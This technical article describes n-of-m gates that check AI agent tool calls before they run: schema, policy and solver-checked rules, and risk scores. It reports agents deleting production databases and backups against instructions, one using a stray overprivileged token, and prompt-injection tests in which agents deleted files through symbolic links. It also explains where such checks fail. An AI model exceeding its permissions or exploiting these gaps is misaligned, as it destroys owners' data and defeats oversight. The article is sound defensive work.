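# n-of-m validation of AI agent actions: isolated policy, schema and risk checks before execution

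## The gate between an agent's proposal and its execution

An n-of-m gate is a safety control between an AI agent and the systems it can change. It lets an action run only if at least n of m separate checks approve it. A 2-of-3 gate, for example, allows an action if any two checks approve it and blocks it if any two reject it. Some checks are ordinary programs that compare the action with fixed rules, and others are language models that judge whether the action makes sense in context. Banks, missile crews and designers of fault-tolerant computers have used versions of the idea for decades. Most designs for AI agents date only from 2026, and no standard has emerged yet.

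### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a program that connects the model to tools, which are functions that query a database, run a shell command, send a message or transfer money. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. The surrounding software executes the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop can be very simple. The test agent in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) had three tools (run a statement, list the database's contents, report back) and up to 15 turns per task.

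In a loop like this, very little checks the model's text before it takes effect. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, points out that the decision to execute currently depends either on the model's training, which makes bad requests rarer but rules none out, or on whatever input checks the application's developers wrote.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a database agent that must keep disk use below 80 per cent. After a storage alert, the agent finds a backup volume at 95 per cent of capacity. Pruning old backups is a sensible way to free space, but the volume's /backups/active/ directory holds the production database's only restore points. The agent takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and proposes a shell command that deletes everything in the directory.

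The command has valid syntax, matches the patterns the agent may use, and is within the permissions of the agent's role in Kubernetes, the software that manages the cluster. The database would keep working after the command ran, and the loss would become apparent only when a disk failed and someone needed a backup.

He and Yu invented the scenario, but experiments and incidents come close to it. Kaya and colleagues told agents that disk usage was at 95 per cent and that they should reduce it, "whatever is taking the most room"; some of the agents dropped the backup copy of the orders table. With the databases on their default settings, 215 of the 392 trials that ended in loss lost only that copy, though some of these came from a second task, which told the agent to remove everything not on a list that omitted the copy. The agents ran on small downloadable models, much weaker than the best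 of 2026. Kaya and colleagues also recount incidents at working companies. In February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted the production database and its automated snapshots, and the data was recovered a day later only because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot internally. In April an agent at PocketOS deleted the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated attacks disclosed since 2022, includes an earlier case from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

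### Why the check has to come before execution

Much of the work on language model safety focuses on what models write. A text filter can catch an insult or a recipe for poison, but a request to clear out a directory contains nothing offensive, and whether it is dangerous depends on what the directory holds. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) therefore proposes a three-step protocol in which the model proposes a structured action, a separate program decides whether to allow it, and a trusted component executes it. The model can still suggest something unsafe in text. Under the paper's theorem, however, no sequence of model outputs can make a denied action run, provided that the deciding program is correct and every action passes through it. The theorem covers only denied actions, so it does not rule out the deletion of a backup if the program's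 rules allow it.

Logs come too late to prevent this kind of harm. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* considered recording breaches instead of preventing them. It compared this approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, where a thief can still take the papers but the damage reveals the theft. Computer systems rarely relied on this approach, it noted, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. Even an accurate log cannot bring back a deleted restore point. Logs can also miss a danger that has not yet caused harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers whose coding agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents issued commands that drop whole tables. Reviewers found the commands authorised and benign, and no production data was lost, but the event records showed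 only individual commands, not the standing access that made them possible.

Under that arrangement, the developers switched off approval prompts because the prompts interrupted their work. The paper offers this only as an anecdote, but it fits He and Yu's objection to relying on human review, that people who must approve dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly. Sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed environment, have a different gap. Uchibeke explains that they do not stop a legitimate-looking call with harmful arguments inside the permitted area, which for the database agent includes the backup volume.

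The remaining step is to stop each tool call and examine it before it takes effect. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, and LangChain, a library for building agents, already offer hooks, which are points where the software can wait for an outside decision before it executes a call. Uchibeke, of APort Technologies, uses these hooks for a single policy check that fails closed, meaning the call does not run if the checking service is unavailable.

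### One action through the gate

A single check is a single point of failure. A rule may have a gap, and a reviewing model may repeat the agent's misreading or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a log file it reads. The n-of-m design is meant to prevent one mistaken or compromised check from letting a harmful action through. A validator is a program or language model that examines a proposed action and votes to approve or reject it. The gate counts the votes and is the only component that can let the action run. The n-of-m rule sets how many approvals the gate requires.

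He and Yu's prototype takes an action through six phases, and the backup deletion shows what happens in each. The agent submits a structured proposal instead of running the command itself. The proposal names the volume, operation and path, and includes the alert, the disk readings and a stated reason as evidence. Control software then estimates how much harm the action could do, chooses the validators and sends each one the proposal. Each validator works in its own sealed container, with a read-only copy of the relevant system state, and cannot change anything. It returns a signed vote that identifies the exact action it judged, and its container shuts down. The control software collects the votes, verifies the signatures and applies the approval rule. Finally, the gate repeats the verification itself. If every check passes, it makes the change; otherwise, it leaves the system unchanged and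 the administrators receive a record of the refusal.

Suppose the gate has three validators and gives their votes equal weight. A schema check finds every required field present and of the right type, and approves. A policy check finds that the agent's role may delete files on this volume at this hour, and also approves. The third validator is a language model assigned to protect recovery. It compares the path with the list of restore points, finds that the directory holds the only ones, and rejects. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the deletion is blocked. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it goes ahead because the schema and policy checks both approved it, correctly by their own criteria, but neither checked whether it would remove the restore points.

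The numbers n and m mean little without knowing what each validator checks. Counting votes works best when validators answer the same question, because one can then correct another's mistake. When validators have different jobs, the gate needs a way to make one objection count for more than one vote. He and Yu's rule adds up weighted approvals, compares the total against a threshold that rises with the risk, and gives certain validators, such as one responsible for backups, a veto.

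A gate can err by approving an unsafe action or rejecting a safe one. Raising n makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. If every action requires unanimity (n = m), one faulty or unreachable validator halts all work.

The gate can work only if the agent has no other way to act. Saltzer and Schroeder call this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies it in a design where only the gate can turn a proposal into an executable call. An agent that keeps its own database password can ignore the vote. The PocketOS agent had no such password for the volume it deleted, but it found an access token in an unrelated file, and that token had too much authority. A gate in front of the agent's usual tools would not have stopped the deletion unless it also covered everything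 that token could reach.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precedent for this gate is the two-person rule. In a Minuteman missile crew, each officer holds one launch key, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to turn both. In accounting, separation of duties similarly prevents the employee who requests a payment from approving it. Saltzer and Schroeder brought the principle into computing as "separation of privilege", crediting the observation to Roger Needham. Once two parties hold the two keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. For an agent, the accident could be a misread directory name, the deception a hidden instruction in a log file, and the breach of trust a validator under an attacker's control.

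Requiring two keys to turn is a 2-of-2 rule, which fails if either key is lost. The general threshold came from cryptography. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a secret into m pieces so that any n of them recover it while n − 1 reveal nothing. (Shamir writes k for n and n for m.) The method hides the secret in a random polynomial of degree n − 1 and gives each holder one point on the curve. Any n points determine the polynomial, but with one fewer, every possible secret fits equally well. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the owners can lose two pieces and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals two learns nothing. Shamir's example was a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. He also saw that choosing n and m involves a trade-off between how many holders are needed to act and how many can block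 action. The scheme does not test the holders' judgement, since a piece of the secret is equally valid whether or not its holder has read the cheque.

The worst-case model of a faulty validator comes from fault-tolerant computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting messages. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals must make up more than two-thirds of the total to be sure of agreeing. Engineers now call a component Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, including by lying and colluding, and designers of gates apply the term to validators. Lamport, Shostak and Pease also wanted to prevent a few traitors from bringing about a bad plan, but they acknowledged that they did not try to define one. This limits how far their work applies to an agent's gate, whose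 main task is to tell good plans from bad. He and Yu give the example of a set of database servers running a flawless agreement protocol, which would agree on the backup deletion and carry it out on every copy.

N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s, comes closest to a panel of fallible judges. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and a voting component compares the outputs, on the assumption that different people make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 and found that independently written versions could fail together. A gate whose validators are similar language models could have the same problem.

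### What exists so far

Most current gates are research prototypes, drafts or early products, and many divide or layer their checks instead of counting votes. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a company's written policy into rules that a program applies to each tool call. *AgentKernel* (2026) runs fast rule checks on every action and uses a language model only for ambiguous or high-impact ones. *KAIJU* (2026) splits its decision into four separately controlled concerns, so that an attacker who gains control of one does not control the whole gate. These concerns include which tools the agent may use, how far the current task allows it to go, and how much damage the tool can do.

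Fewer proposals involve an actual vote. *Quantum-Resilient Consensus Framework for Safe Critical Actions in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Niranjan M M, 2026) suggests that a quorum of fellow agents should approve any destructive step, such as deleting a production database. The proposal has no implementation, and it is rough. It bases its digital signatures on Kyber, a key-exchange method that does not produce signatures. The researchers He and Yu built their gate, as an extension that intercepts changes to a Kubernetes cluster. They tested it on 500 scenarios generated from templates, none of which were live production changes. They recommend it only for slow, high-stakes work, such as database migrations and changes to access rights, where a few seconds of delay do no harm.

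## Schema and policy checks

The validators in a gate that need the least compute are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. A schema check tests whether a proposed action is well formed, with the required fields, the right types and allowed values. A policy check compares the action with written rules on who may do what, to which resource and when. An attacker cannot change either check's verdict by persuasion, and both return the same verdict for the same input, but they test only the conditions that someone has written into them.

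### Checking the form of the request

A schema check has little to work with if the agent sends raw shell commands, because almost any string is a possible command. He and Yu have the agent fill in a structured contract instead, and they print one for pruning old backups. Adapted to the deletion of the restore points, it comes down to six fields:

```
action:          PruneFiles
namespace:       database
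volume:          backup-db-vol-01
path:            /backups/active/
threshold_days:  0
reason:          "backup volume at 95% of capacity"
```

The threshold sets how old a file must be before the tool deletes it, so 0 clears the whole directory.

The check begins by parsing the text into named fields with values. If parsing fails, the gate rejects the proposal. Two programs can parse the same text differently. For example, if a proposal in JSON, the usual format for tool calls, contains the field "path" twice, some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so a validator could approve one directory while the tool empties another. The gate avoids this if it parses the proposal once and passes the resulting object, not the original text, to the validators and the tool.

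Next, the check rejects any field that the schema does not list. JSON Schema, the common language for describing such formats, permits extra fields unless the schema's author forbids them. An extra field is dangerous when the validators ignore it but the tool acts on it. For example, a delete request might include an unlisted option that also deletes subdirectories. The AWS guidance page *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends forbidding extra fields in every tool's schema and listing the permitted values for any field that has only a few.

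The check then tests types, ranges, lengths and formats. A range needs both a lower and an upper limit. Uchibeke's example refund policy requires the amount to be a number and denies any amount above a limit, but as printed it would accept a negative refund. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) found a similar gap in a working prototype, which rejected signed records that were too old but accepted one dated ten minutes in the future because its age was negative.

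Some model services can enforce a schema while the model generates its output, which prevents malformed calls. AWS considers this a useful extra layer but still recommends a check just before the tool runs. It says a common mistake is to believe that parameters need no validation when they come from the agent's own reasoning. Malformed calls turned up in a public contest Uchibeke ran, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transfers it should not make. The policy engine denied 2,419 calls, of which 173 had missing fields, wrong types or incomplete context.

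For the backup proposal, the schema check would catch a missing path, the word "all" in place of a number of days, an action that is not on the list, or an extra field. The proposal as it stands passes. The path is valid, and so is 0 days, unless the schema's author set a higher minimum. A minimum of 30 would have protected any backup from the past month, but the last remaining restore point may well be older than that. The schema check misses the agent's error because the agent misunderstood the word "active", and no field in the schema defines that word.

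### One spelling for each action

The last step of the schema check converts the proposal to canonical form, a single standard spelling for each action. The paths `/backups/active/`, `/backups/./active` and `/backups/historical/../active/` all normally lead to the same directory, but a rule that matches only the first spelling would miss the other two.

The simplest way to standardise a path is lexical, meaning that the program works only on the text, without reading the disk. It drops each "." and removes each ".." along with the directory name before it, then tests whether the result lies under the permitted directory. This fails when the disk contains symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another location, because a link inside the permitted directory can point to any location outside it.

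Leong compared a lexical path check with one that resolves links before comparing paths. The tests used a sandbox with a real directory tree and agents running on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software around the agents had permission to delete files only inside one temporary directory, and the agents read a planted message that asked for a deletion. In 36 of the trials, the message named a link inside the permitted directory that led out of it. The agents made 34 attempts to delete through these links. The lexical check allowed all 34, while the link-resolving check denied them. Leong enforced only the link-resolving check's decisions, so no file outside the directory was deleted. Had the lexical check decided, the sandbox would have deleted something outside the directory in 28 of the 36 trials. On a fixed set of nine test paths, the lexical check was wrong about the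 two that involved links, and the link-resolving check made no errors.

The sandbox contained only one link. Leong did not test hard links, which give one file two equally valid names, so there is no link to resolve. The trials also did not cover changes to the file system between the check and the deletion.

A schema check that resolves links needs the actual file system or an exact copy of its links, while a lexical check can run anywhere. A validator in a sealed container may have neither, so it is simpler for the control software to resolve the links once, before sending out the proposal. Every validator then votes on the same object.

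In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), the agent sees only stand-in names for machines, such as "Node-A7x", and the control software translates each one back to a real machine after approval. The stand-ins are meant to keep confidential details from an outside model, but they also remove alternative spellings, because the agent has only one name for each machine.

### Evaluating a rule

A policy rule typically names a subject (who is acting), an action, a resource and the conditions under which the action may go ahead. The program that evaluates such rules is a policy engine. A rule for the backup volume might look like this:

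```
permit prune-backups when
    subject    has the role   database-maintenance
    action     is             PruneFiles
    resource   is             a volume in namespace database
    path       is inside      /backups/
    time       is between     01:00 and 05:00
deny everything else
```

Suppose the storage alert comes at 02:10. The agent has the maintenance role, the action is PruneFiles, the volume belongs to the database namespace, the path lies under `/backups/`, and the time is within the allowed window. All the conditions are met, so the policy check approves the deletion. At 09:00 the time condition would fail, and the engine would deny the deletion.

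The missing condition is that at least one restore point must remain after the deletion. This is easy to write once someone has thought of it. The engine would check the list of restore points, find that none would remain, and deny the action. Whoever writes the condition must still define it correctly. The contract that He and Yu print includes a safeguard named "active-restores-exist", but its query counts storage volumes that carry the backup label. A volume still exists after someone empties it, so the deletion would satisfy the safeguard.

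*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a rule for bank transfers with much more detailed conditions. The agent must declare an approved purpose, have a good enough record of past behaviour, and already hold permission to read the balance. A trusted source must also support the recipient's name, not just text that the agent happened to read. If every condition holds, the agent receives permission for a single transfer within 30 seconds. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) similarly turns an approval into permission for a named action on a named resource for a limited time.

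The engine also needs facts, which *NOMOS* accepts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. If a planted document leads the agent to claim that the user has approved a payment, that claim does not affect the verdict.

A fact may also be missing, in which case the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. *NOMOS* distinguishes prohibitions, which block a call while some condition holds, from preconditions, which block a call until some condition holds. If the list of restore points is unavailable, the prohibition "block the deletion if it removes the last restore point" lets the deletion go ahead, because the engine cannot establish the condition. The precondition "block the deletion until the list shows that a restore point will remain" blocks it. The *NOMOS* compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

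The last line of the example, "deny everything else", is the default. Uchibeke's engine denies a call if the agent's credential is inactive, if the credential does not list the requested capability, or if no policy covers that capability. It checks individual rules only after these tests. *NOMOS*, by default, allows a call that no rule covers. Default deny is safer, but someone must write a rule for every legitimate action. The gate's list of privileged tools also matters. Three calls in Leong's sandbox named a code-execution tool that was not on the list. The sandbox returned a dummy result and ran nothing, but a live system with such a tool would have needed a rule for it.

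Rules can also conflict. If one permits an action and another forbids it, the safest convention is to deny the action. Uchibeke's individual rules can only deny, so a single match stops the call, whatever the order of the rules. When two rules demand contradictory states before the same tool can run, *NOMOS* removes the tool from both rules. This is riskier, because it prevents a permanent block but leaves the tool without either safeguard. Rules can also block each other in a circle, where each one forbids the tool that would satisfy the other. *NOMOS* tests rules for deadlock one at a time, and it loaded a pair like this without reporting a problem.

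Suresh and Gao analyse the whole policy before deployment. Their program reports legitimate tasks that the rules make impossible, as well as permissions that are dangerous only in combination. They acknowledge that the program cannot make up for a policy that permits too much. In Leong's sandbox, for example, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials when the planted message named a target inside the permitted directory. The gate enforced its policy correctly, but the policy had no condition to distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one an attacker had prompted.

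### Rules written by hand

People write the rules for most policy engines. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu) used Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, with rules that limited destructive actions in production, the number of systems one action could affect, and the regions where workloads could run. In a test on 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud infrastructure, 2,500 of them unsafe, the rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe requests (93 per cent). Policy evaluation took a median of 6.8 milliseconds.

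The other 175 obeyed the rules but gave reasons that contradicted the state of the system. One proposed an emergency shutdown of a cluster because of critical heat, although the temperature readings were normal. A separate check compared each stated reason with the readings and rejected all 175. A harmful action with a true reason would pass this check, as in the case of the backup volume, which was at 95 per cent of capacity.

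The 93 per cent figure depends as much on the test requests as on the rules. Many requests were direct violations for which rules can be written in advance, such as deleting an active production database. In He and Yu's later test, where more of the danger depended on context, a set of hand-written rules let through about a third of the unsafe changes.

Uchibeke's contest shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the policy rather than the engine. On the same engine, 74.6 per cent of attempts to extract a transfer succeeded under a permissive policy, while none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. However, the restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would also have blocked legitimate requests. The comparison therefore did not test whether a policy can stop attacks while approving legitimate work, as a useful policy must.

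### Rules compiled from a written policy

*NOMOS* tries to turn a company's existing policy document into rules automatically. A language model reads each clause, picks a condition from a fixed vocabulary and names the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times. An ordinary program compares every candidate rule with the list of available tools and their arguments, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps rules that a majority of the five runs support. Enforcing the rules doesn't involve a language model.

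The tests used the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Structural defects appeared in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until authentication was complete. Other candidates depended on an argument that the tool did not accept. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, *NOMOS* kept ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer.

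A rule can pass these structural tests and still misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. To catch such errors, *NOMOS* replays old conversations and counts how many calls each rule would have blocked in successful ones. The replay flagged the telecom rule because it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay can miss less frequent errors. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows cabin upgrades. In the replay, the compiled rule blocked some of those upgrades, but not often enough to be flagged.

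The rules still greatly reduced violations by an agent running on Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. Without a gate, 66.3 per cent of its state-changing calls broke the airline's policy, and with the gate 2.6 per cent did. For the retailer, the rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. These rates were measured with a separate, hand-written set of rules, so that the compiled rules were not tested against themselves. The rates without a gate depend on how strictly one reads the policies' confirmation clause. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, they are 36.8 per cent for the airline and 13.6 per cent for the retailer, and the gate still lowers both. Of the 40 violations that remained at the retailer under the strict reading, 26 broke clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, so the gate allowed them by default.

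*NOMOS* also tested its gate against attacks on a simulated banking agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the content that an agent reads. The benchmark has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one. Attackers reached their goal in 46.5 per cent of trials without the gate and in none of 288 trials with it. In eight of the gated trials, however, the agent made a payment that the attacker had prompted to someone the customer had paid before. The rule permitted payments to known recipients even if the customer had not asked for them.

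### Rules that a solver has checked

*NOMOS* can find rules that will not work, but it has no general way to find what the rules leave out. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) searches for such gaps with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. To make the search possible, it describes every action with a fixed set of fields, each with only a few possible values. For example, one field gives the source of an argument, and another shows whether a required user approval is outstanding.

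A language model drafts the policy, and people review it. The policy has three layers: the tools and resources that the current task needs, prohibitions that always apply, and conditions that an action must meet in doubtful cases. People also write down safety assertions that the policy must never violate. For each assertion, the solver searches for a record r and a verdict v such that

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v).

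In words, r is a possible record, the policy gives it the verdict v, and that verdict breaks the assertion. If the solver finds such a case, the case shows where the policy fails, and the model revises the draft. If the solver proves that none exists, the policy satisfies the assertion for every possible record.

For the backup volume, the record could have a field for whether any restore points would be left after the deletion, with the values "none" and "some". The assertion would be that the gate never approves a deletion that leaves none. Given the prune-backups rule, the solver would return a case with the right role, path and hour, no restore points left, and the verdict "approve". The rule's author would then see the missing condition. But the solver could find this case only because someone had already included restore points in the record and written an assertion about them.

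The proof also assumes that the record is accurate. Software fills in some fields directly, but a language model fills in those that require reading, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted document. If the model fills in a field incorrectly, the engine applies a sound policy to an inaccurate record.

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on agents running on four different models. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 3–7 per cent to zero, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, attack success fell from 4–11 per cent to 0.7 per cent or less, while the completion rate fell by 0 to 17 points.

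The policies transferred badly between benchmarks. An agent that completed 60 per cent of AgentDyn tasks under a policy built for that benchmark completed only 10 per cent under the one built for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo policy, because it refused most actions. A validator like this would reject nearly everything outside the domain it was built for, so a 2-of-3 rule would in effect require both other validators to approve.

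These results can't be used to rank the three methods, because the tests used different agents, tasks and definitions of failure. But *NOMOS* compares several sources of rules on the same 50 airline tasks, with five attempts at each. It also includes a language-model verifier, which reads the whole conversation before every state-changing call and decides whether to allow the call.

| What decides | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved in all five attempts | Language-model calls by the check |
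|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39.2% | 20.0% | none |
| 16 hand-written rules | 42.8% | 28.0% | 0 |
| 10 rules compiled by a small local model | 47.6% | 32.0% | 0 |
| 14 rules compiled by a frontier model | 46.4% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Language-model verifier | 47.2% | 38.0% | 347 |

The differences between the locally compiled rules and the verifier were not statistically significant, but with only 50 tasks, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while the compiled rules took about three microseconds per decision. When a local model served as the verifier, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts fell to 16 per cent, significantly lower than with the compiled rules.

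A related audit in *NOMOS* suggests that language models are poor at applying exact rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, judged a sample of calls against the policy clauses and disagreed with the rule-based checker in 77 cases. In 30 of these, the transcript showed that the model had a fact wrong. In four of those, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. A few lines of code can settle such questions reliably, so it makes sense to leave them to the policy check and keep the language model for judgements that can't be written as rules.

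### Running the same check several times

A gate could collect its approvals from three copies of one policy check on separate machines, which protects against some failures. If one machine crashes, the other two can still supply the approvals that a 2-of-3 rule requires. If an attacker takes over one machine and makes it approve everything, that one approval is not enough to let an action run. Disagreement between the copies is also a useful warning sign, since intact copies with the same rules and data always return the same verdict.

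That same property means that extra copies can't correct a wrong rule. Three copies of the prune-backups rule would all approve the deletion. If a rule approves a fraction q of unsafe actions, a gate made of identical copies approves the same fraction for any n and m. Adding identical copies of He and Yu's hand-written rules would not have stopped any of the 175 unsafe requests that passed them.

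Repetition can fail in the same way when the source of the verdict varies from run to run. The *NOMOS* compiler had the same language model read each policy five times and took a majority vote. When the researchers switched off the structural test for deadlocks but kept the vote, the rule that blocked authentication until authentication had already happened entered the retailer's final set, because the model had made the same mistake in most of its readings. A simple program that compared the rule with the list of tools caught it.

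Different implementations of one rule can expose errors that copies of a single implementation would share. Leong's two path checks were both meant to limit deletion to the temporary directory, but they disagreed on all 34 attempts that went through the link. A 2-of-2 rule would have refused all 34, even though two copies of the lexical check would have approved them.

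## Risk scores and thresholds

The example schema and policy checks approve both the deletion of a redundant old backup and the deletion of the last restore points. A risk score is a numerical estimate of how much harm an action could do. The gate compares it with one or more thresholds to decide how much more checking the action needs.

The risk score estimates how much damage an action would do if it were a mistake. The validators decide whether it is one. Dropping a retired database therefore scores high even if it is deliberate, and a careless restart of a test server scores low.

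### What goes into the score

He and Yu calculate a "consequence score" from five inputs, each between 0 and 1. The last column below shows ratings for the backup deletion. These are invented for illustration, except the 1 for irreversibility, which is He and Yu's rating for raw file deletion.

| Input | What it measures | Backup deletion |
|---|---|---|
| B (blast radius) | How much of the infrastructure the action affects | 0.3 |
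| P (privilege) | How much authority the action requires | 0.8 |
| I (irreversibility) | How hard the action is to undo | 1 |
| Data (sensitivity) | How confidential the data is | 0.5 |
| U (uncertainty) | How much evidence is missing or out of date | 0.5 |

None of these inputs directly measures how badly the owner needs the data. The last restore points and a folder of scratch files both score 1 for irreversibility.

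Independent designs use similar factors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, rates an action by the sensitivity of the data, whether the change persists, and whether the effects reach beyond one user's session. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) grades data from 0 for public information to 3 for health records and private keys. It judges irreversibility from the verbs in a tool's description and the type of web request the tool makes. This method takes little effort but depends on an accurate description.

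*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would also count warning signs in how the request arose, such as the influence of untrusted text or a departure from the agent's usual sequence of tools. He and Yu's uncertainty input covers only gaps in the evidence, so a deletion prompted by a planted message could get the same score as one the owner wanted.

A designer must also choose between scoring the tool and scoring the request. *STARS* (2026) separates a tool's general capabilities from the risk of using it for a particular request and context. A fixed score per tool is easy to audit, but it would give every PruneFiles call the same score, whether the call removes files older than a year or empties the directory.

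### He and Yu's formula

The formula first calculates a base score and then raises it for uncertainty:

```
base = max(B × P,  γ × I,  λ × Data)
R    = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × U)
```

The weights γ, λ and η lie between 0 and 1 and set how much irreversibility, sensitivity and uncertainty count. With invented weights of γ = 0.9, λ = 0.8 and η = 0.4, the backup deletion works out as follows:

```
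B × P    = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
γ × I    = 0.9 × 1   = 0.90
λ × Data = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

base = 0.90
R    = 1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5)
     = 1 − 0.10 × 0.80
     = 0.92
```

Uncertainty raises the risk score by a fraction of the gap between the base score and 1. Here the base score is 0.90 and the fraction is one fifth, so the score rises by only 0.02, to 0.92. The same uncertainty would raise a base score of 0.20 to 0.36, so missing evidence adds the most to the scores of actions that otherwise look harmless.

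With η at 0.4, this effect can raise the score of an action with a base score of 0 to at most 0.4, however little is known about the action. That is a weakness when the base score is low only because nobody recognised the action as irreversible. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, handles unknown risk more strictly. Its *Security & Action Confirmation* lists four risk levels, LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and UNKNOWN, and by default a person must confirm any action rated UNKNOWN. However, if one analyser returns LOW and another returns UNKNOWN, the default result is LOW.

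### Why the largest term decides

He and Yu take the maximum because an irreversible deletion is dangerous even if the data is not confidential. An average would understate that danger. The three terms for the backup deletion average 0.51, which would make the final score 0.61 instead of 0.92. Adding a fourth term on which the deletion scored zero would lower the score further without making the deletion any safer.

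A plain sum has the opposite fault, because many small risks can outweigh a large one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) shows this with a score for whole agents that weights each tool from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. If the score adds the weights, eleven read-only tools outweigh one tool that can wire money.

Other systems also use the maximum. *FinHarness* (2026) checks each tool call of a financial agent for five kinds of warning sign and takes the highest of the five values, so one strong sign is enough to produce a high score. OpenHands does the same with its analysers. The stated reason is that they all scan the same input, so their findings are not independent evidence and should not be combined as probabilities.

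Taking the maximum discards every term except the largest, so an action that scores 0.6 on all three terms gets the same base score as one that scores 0.6 on one and zero on the others. *FinHarness* recovers some of this information by adding up related signs before it takes the maximum. For example, a large amount adds 0.40 and a suspected injected instruction adds 0.35, but the total for that kind of sign is capped at 0.70.

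One input set too cautiously can also raise the score for a whole class of actions. Because He and Yu give all raw file deletion an irreversibility rating of 1, clearing a scratch folder gets a base score of at least 0.9 under the example weights, just like deleting the restore points. The formula therefore flags both routine and dangerous deletions, and the validators have to tell them apart.

### What a threshold can trigger

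A gate can respond to a higher score by adding validators, demanding more approvals, asking a person or refusing the action. An operator might set up these tiers, which are again invented:

| Risk score | What the action needs |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Schema and policy checks only |
| 0.2 to below 0.5 | 2-of-3 approval |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 4-of-5 approval |
| 0.8 to below 0.95 | 4-of-5 approval and a person's consent |
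| 0.95 and above | The gate refuses |

With a risk score of 0.92, the backup deletion would go to five validators and then to a person. Moving from 2-of-3 to 4-of-5 raises the number of mistaken approvals an unsafe action needs from two to four. Adding validators without raising n would make unsafe actions more likely to pass, since two mistaken approvals are more likely among five validators than among three.

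He and Yu's gate sorts actions into low, medium and high risk tiers, with larger panels in the higher tiers. As the risk score rises, the gate requires more approvals and chooses validators that are less likely to make the same mistakes as one another. If it cannot assemble a suitable panel, it rejects or escalates the action.

A low risk score should never override a fixed rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would use deterministic checks to enforce absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval. The score then determines whether an action that the rules permit needs extra approval or logging.

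The threshold for asking a person also depends on how many requests people can review carefully. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a gate on OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to email, chat, files and a cryptocurrency wallet. The gate allows a tool call, sends it to a person or blocks it, by applying fixed rules to structured evidence about the call and the session instead of calculating a single number. During ordinary tasks the agent made 899 tool calls, of which the gate sent eight to a person (0.89 per cent) and blocked one. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have to review 89 of them.

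The same defence stopped all 169 attacks in another set, 27.2 per cent of which had succeeded without it. It also filtered the text the agent read, so the result cannot be credited to the gate alone. The researchers wrote seven rules specifically for the resources at risk in their tests, and they note that many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside those rules. A company with more resources to protect would probably have more calls to review.

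### Who sets the weights and supplies the inputs

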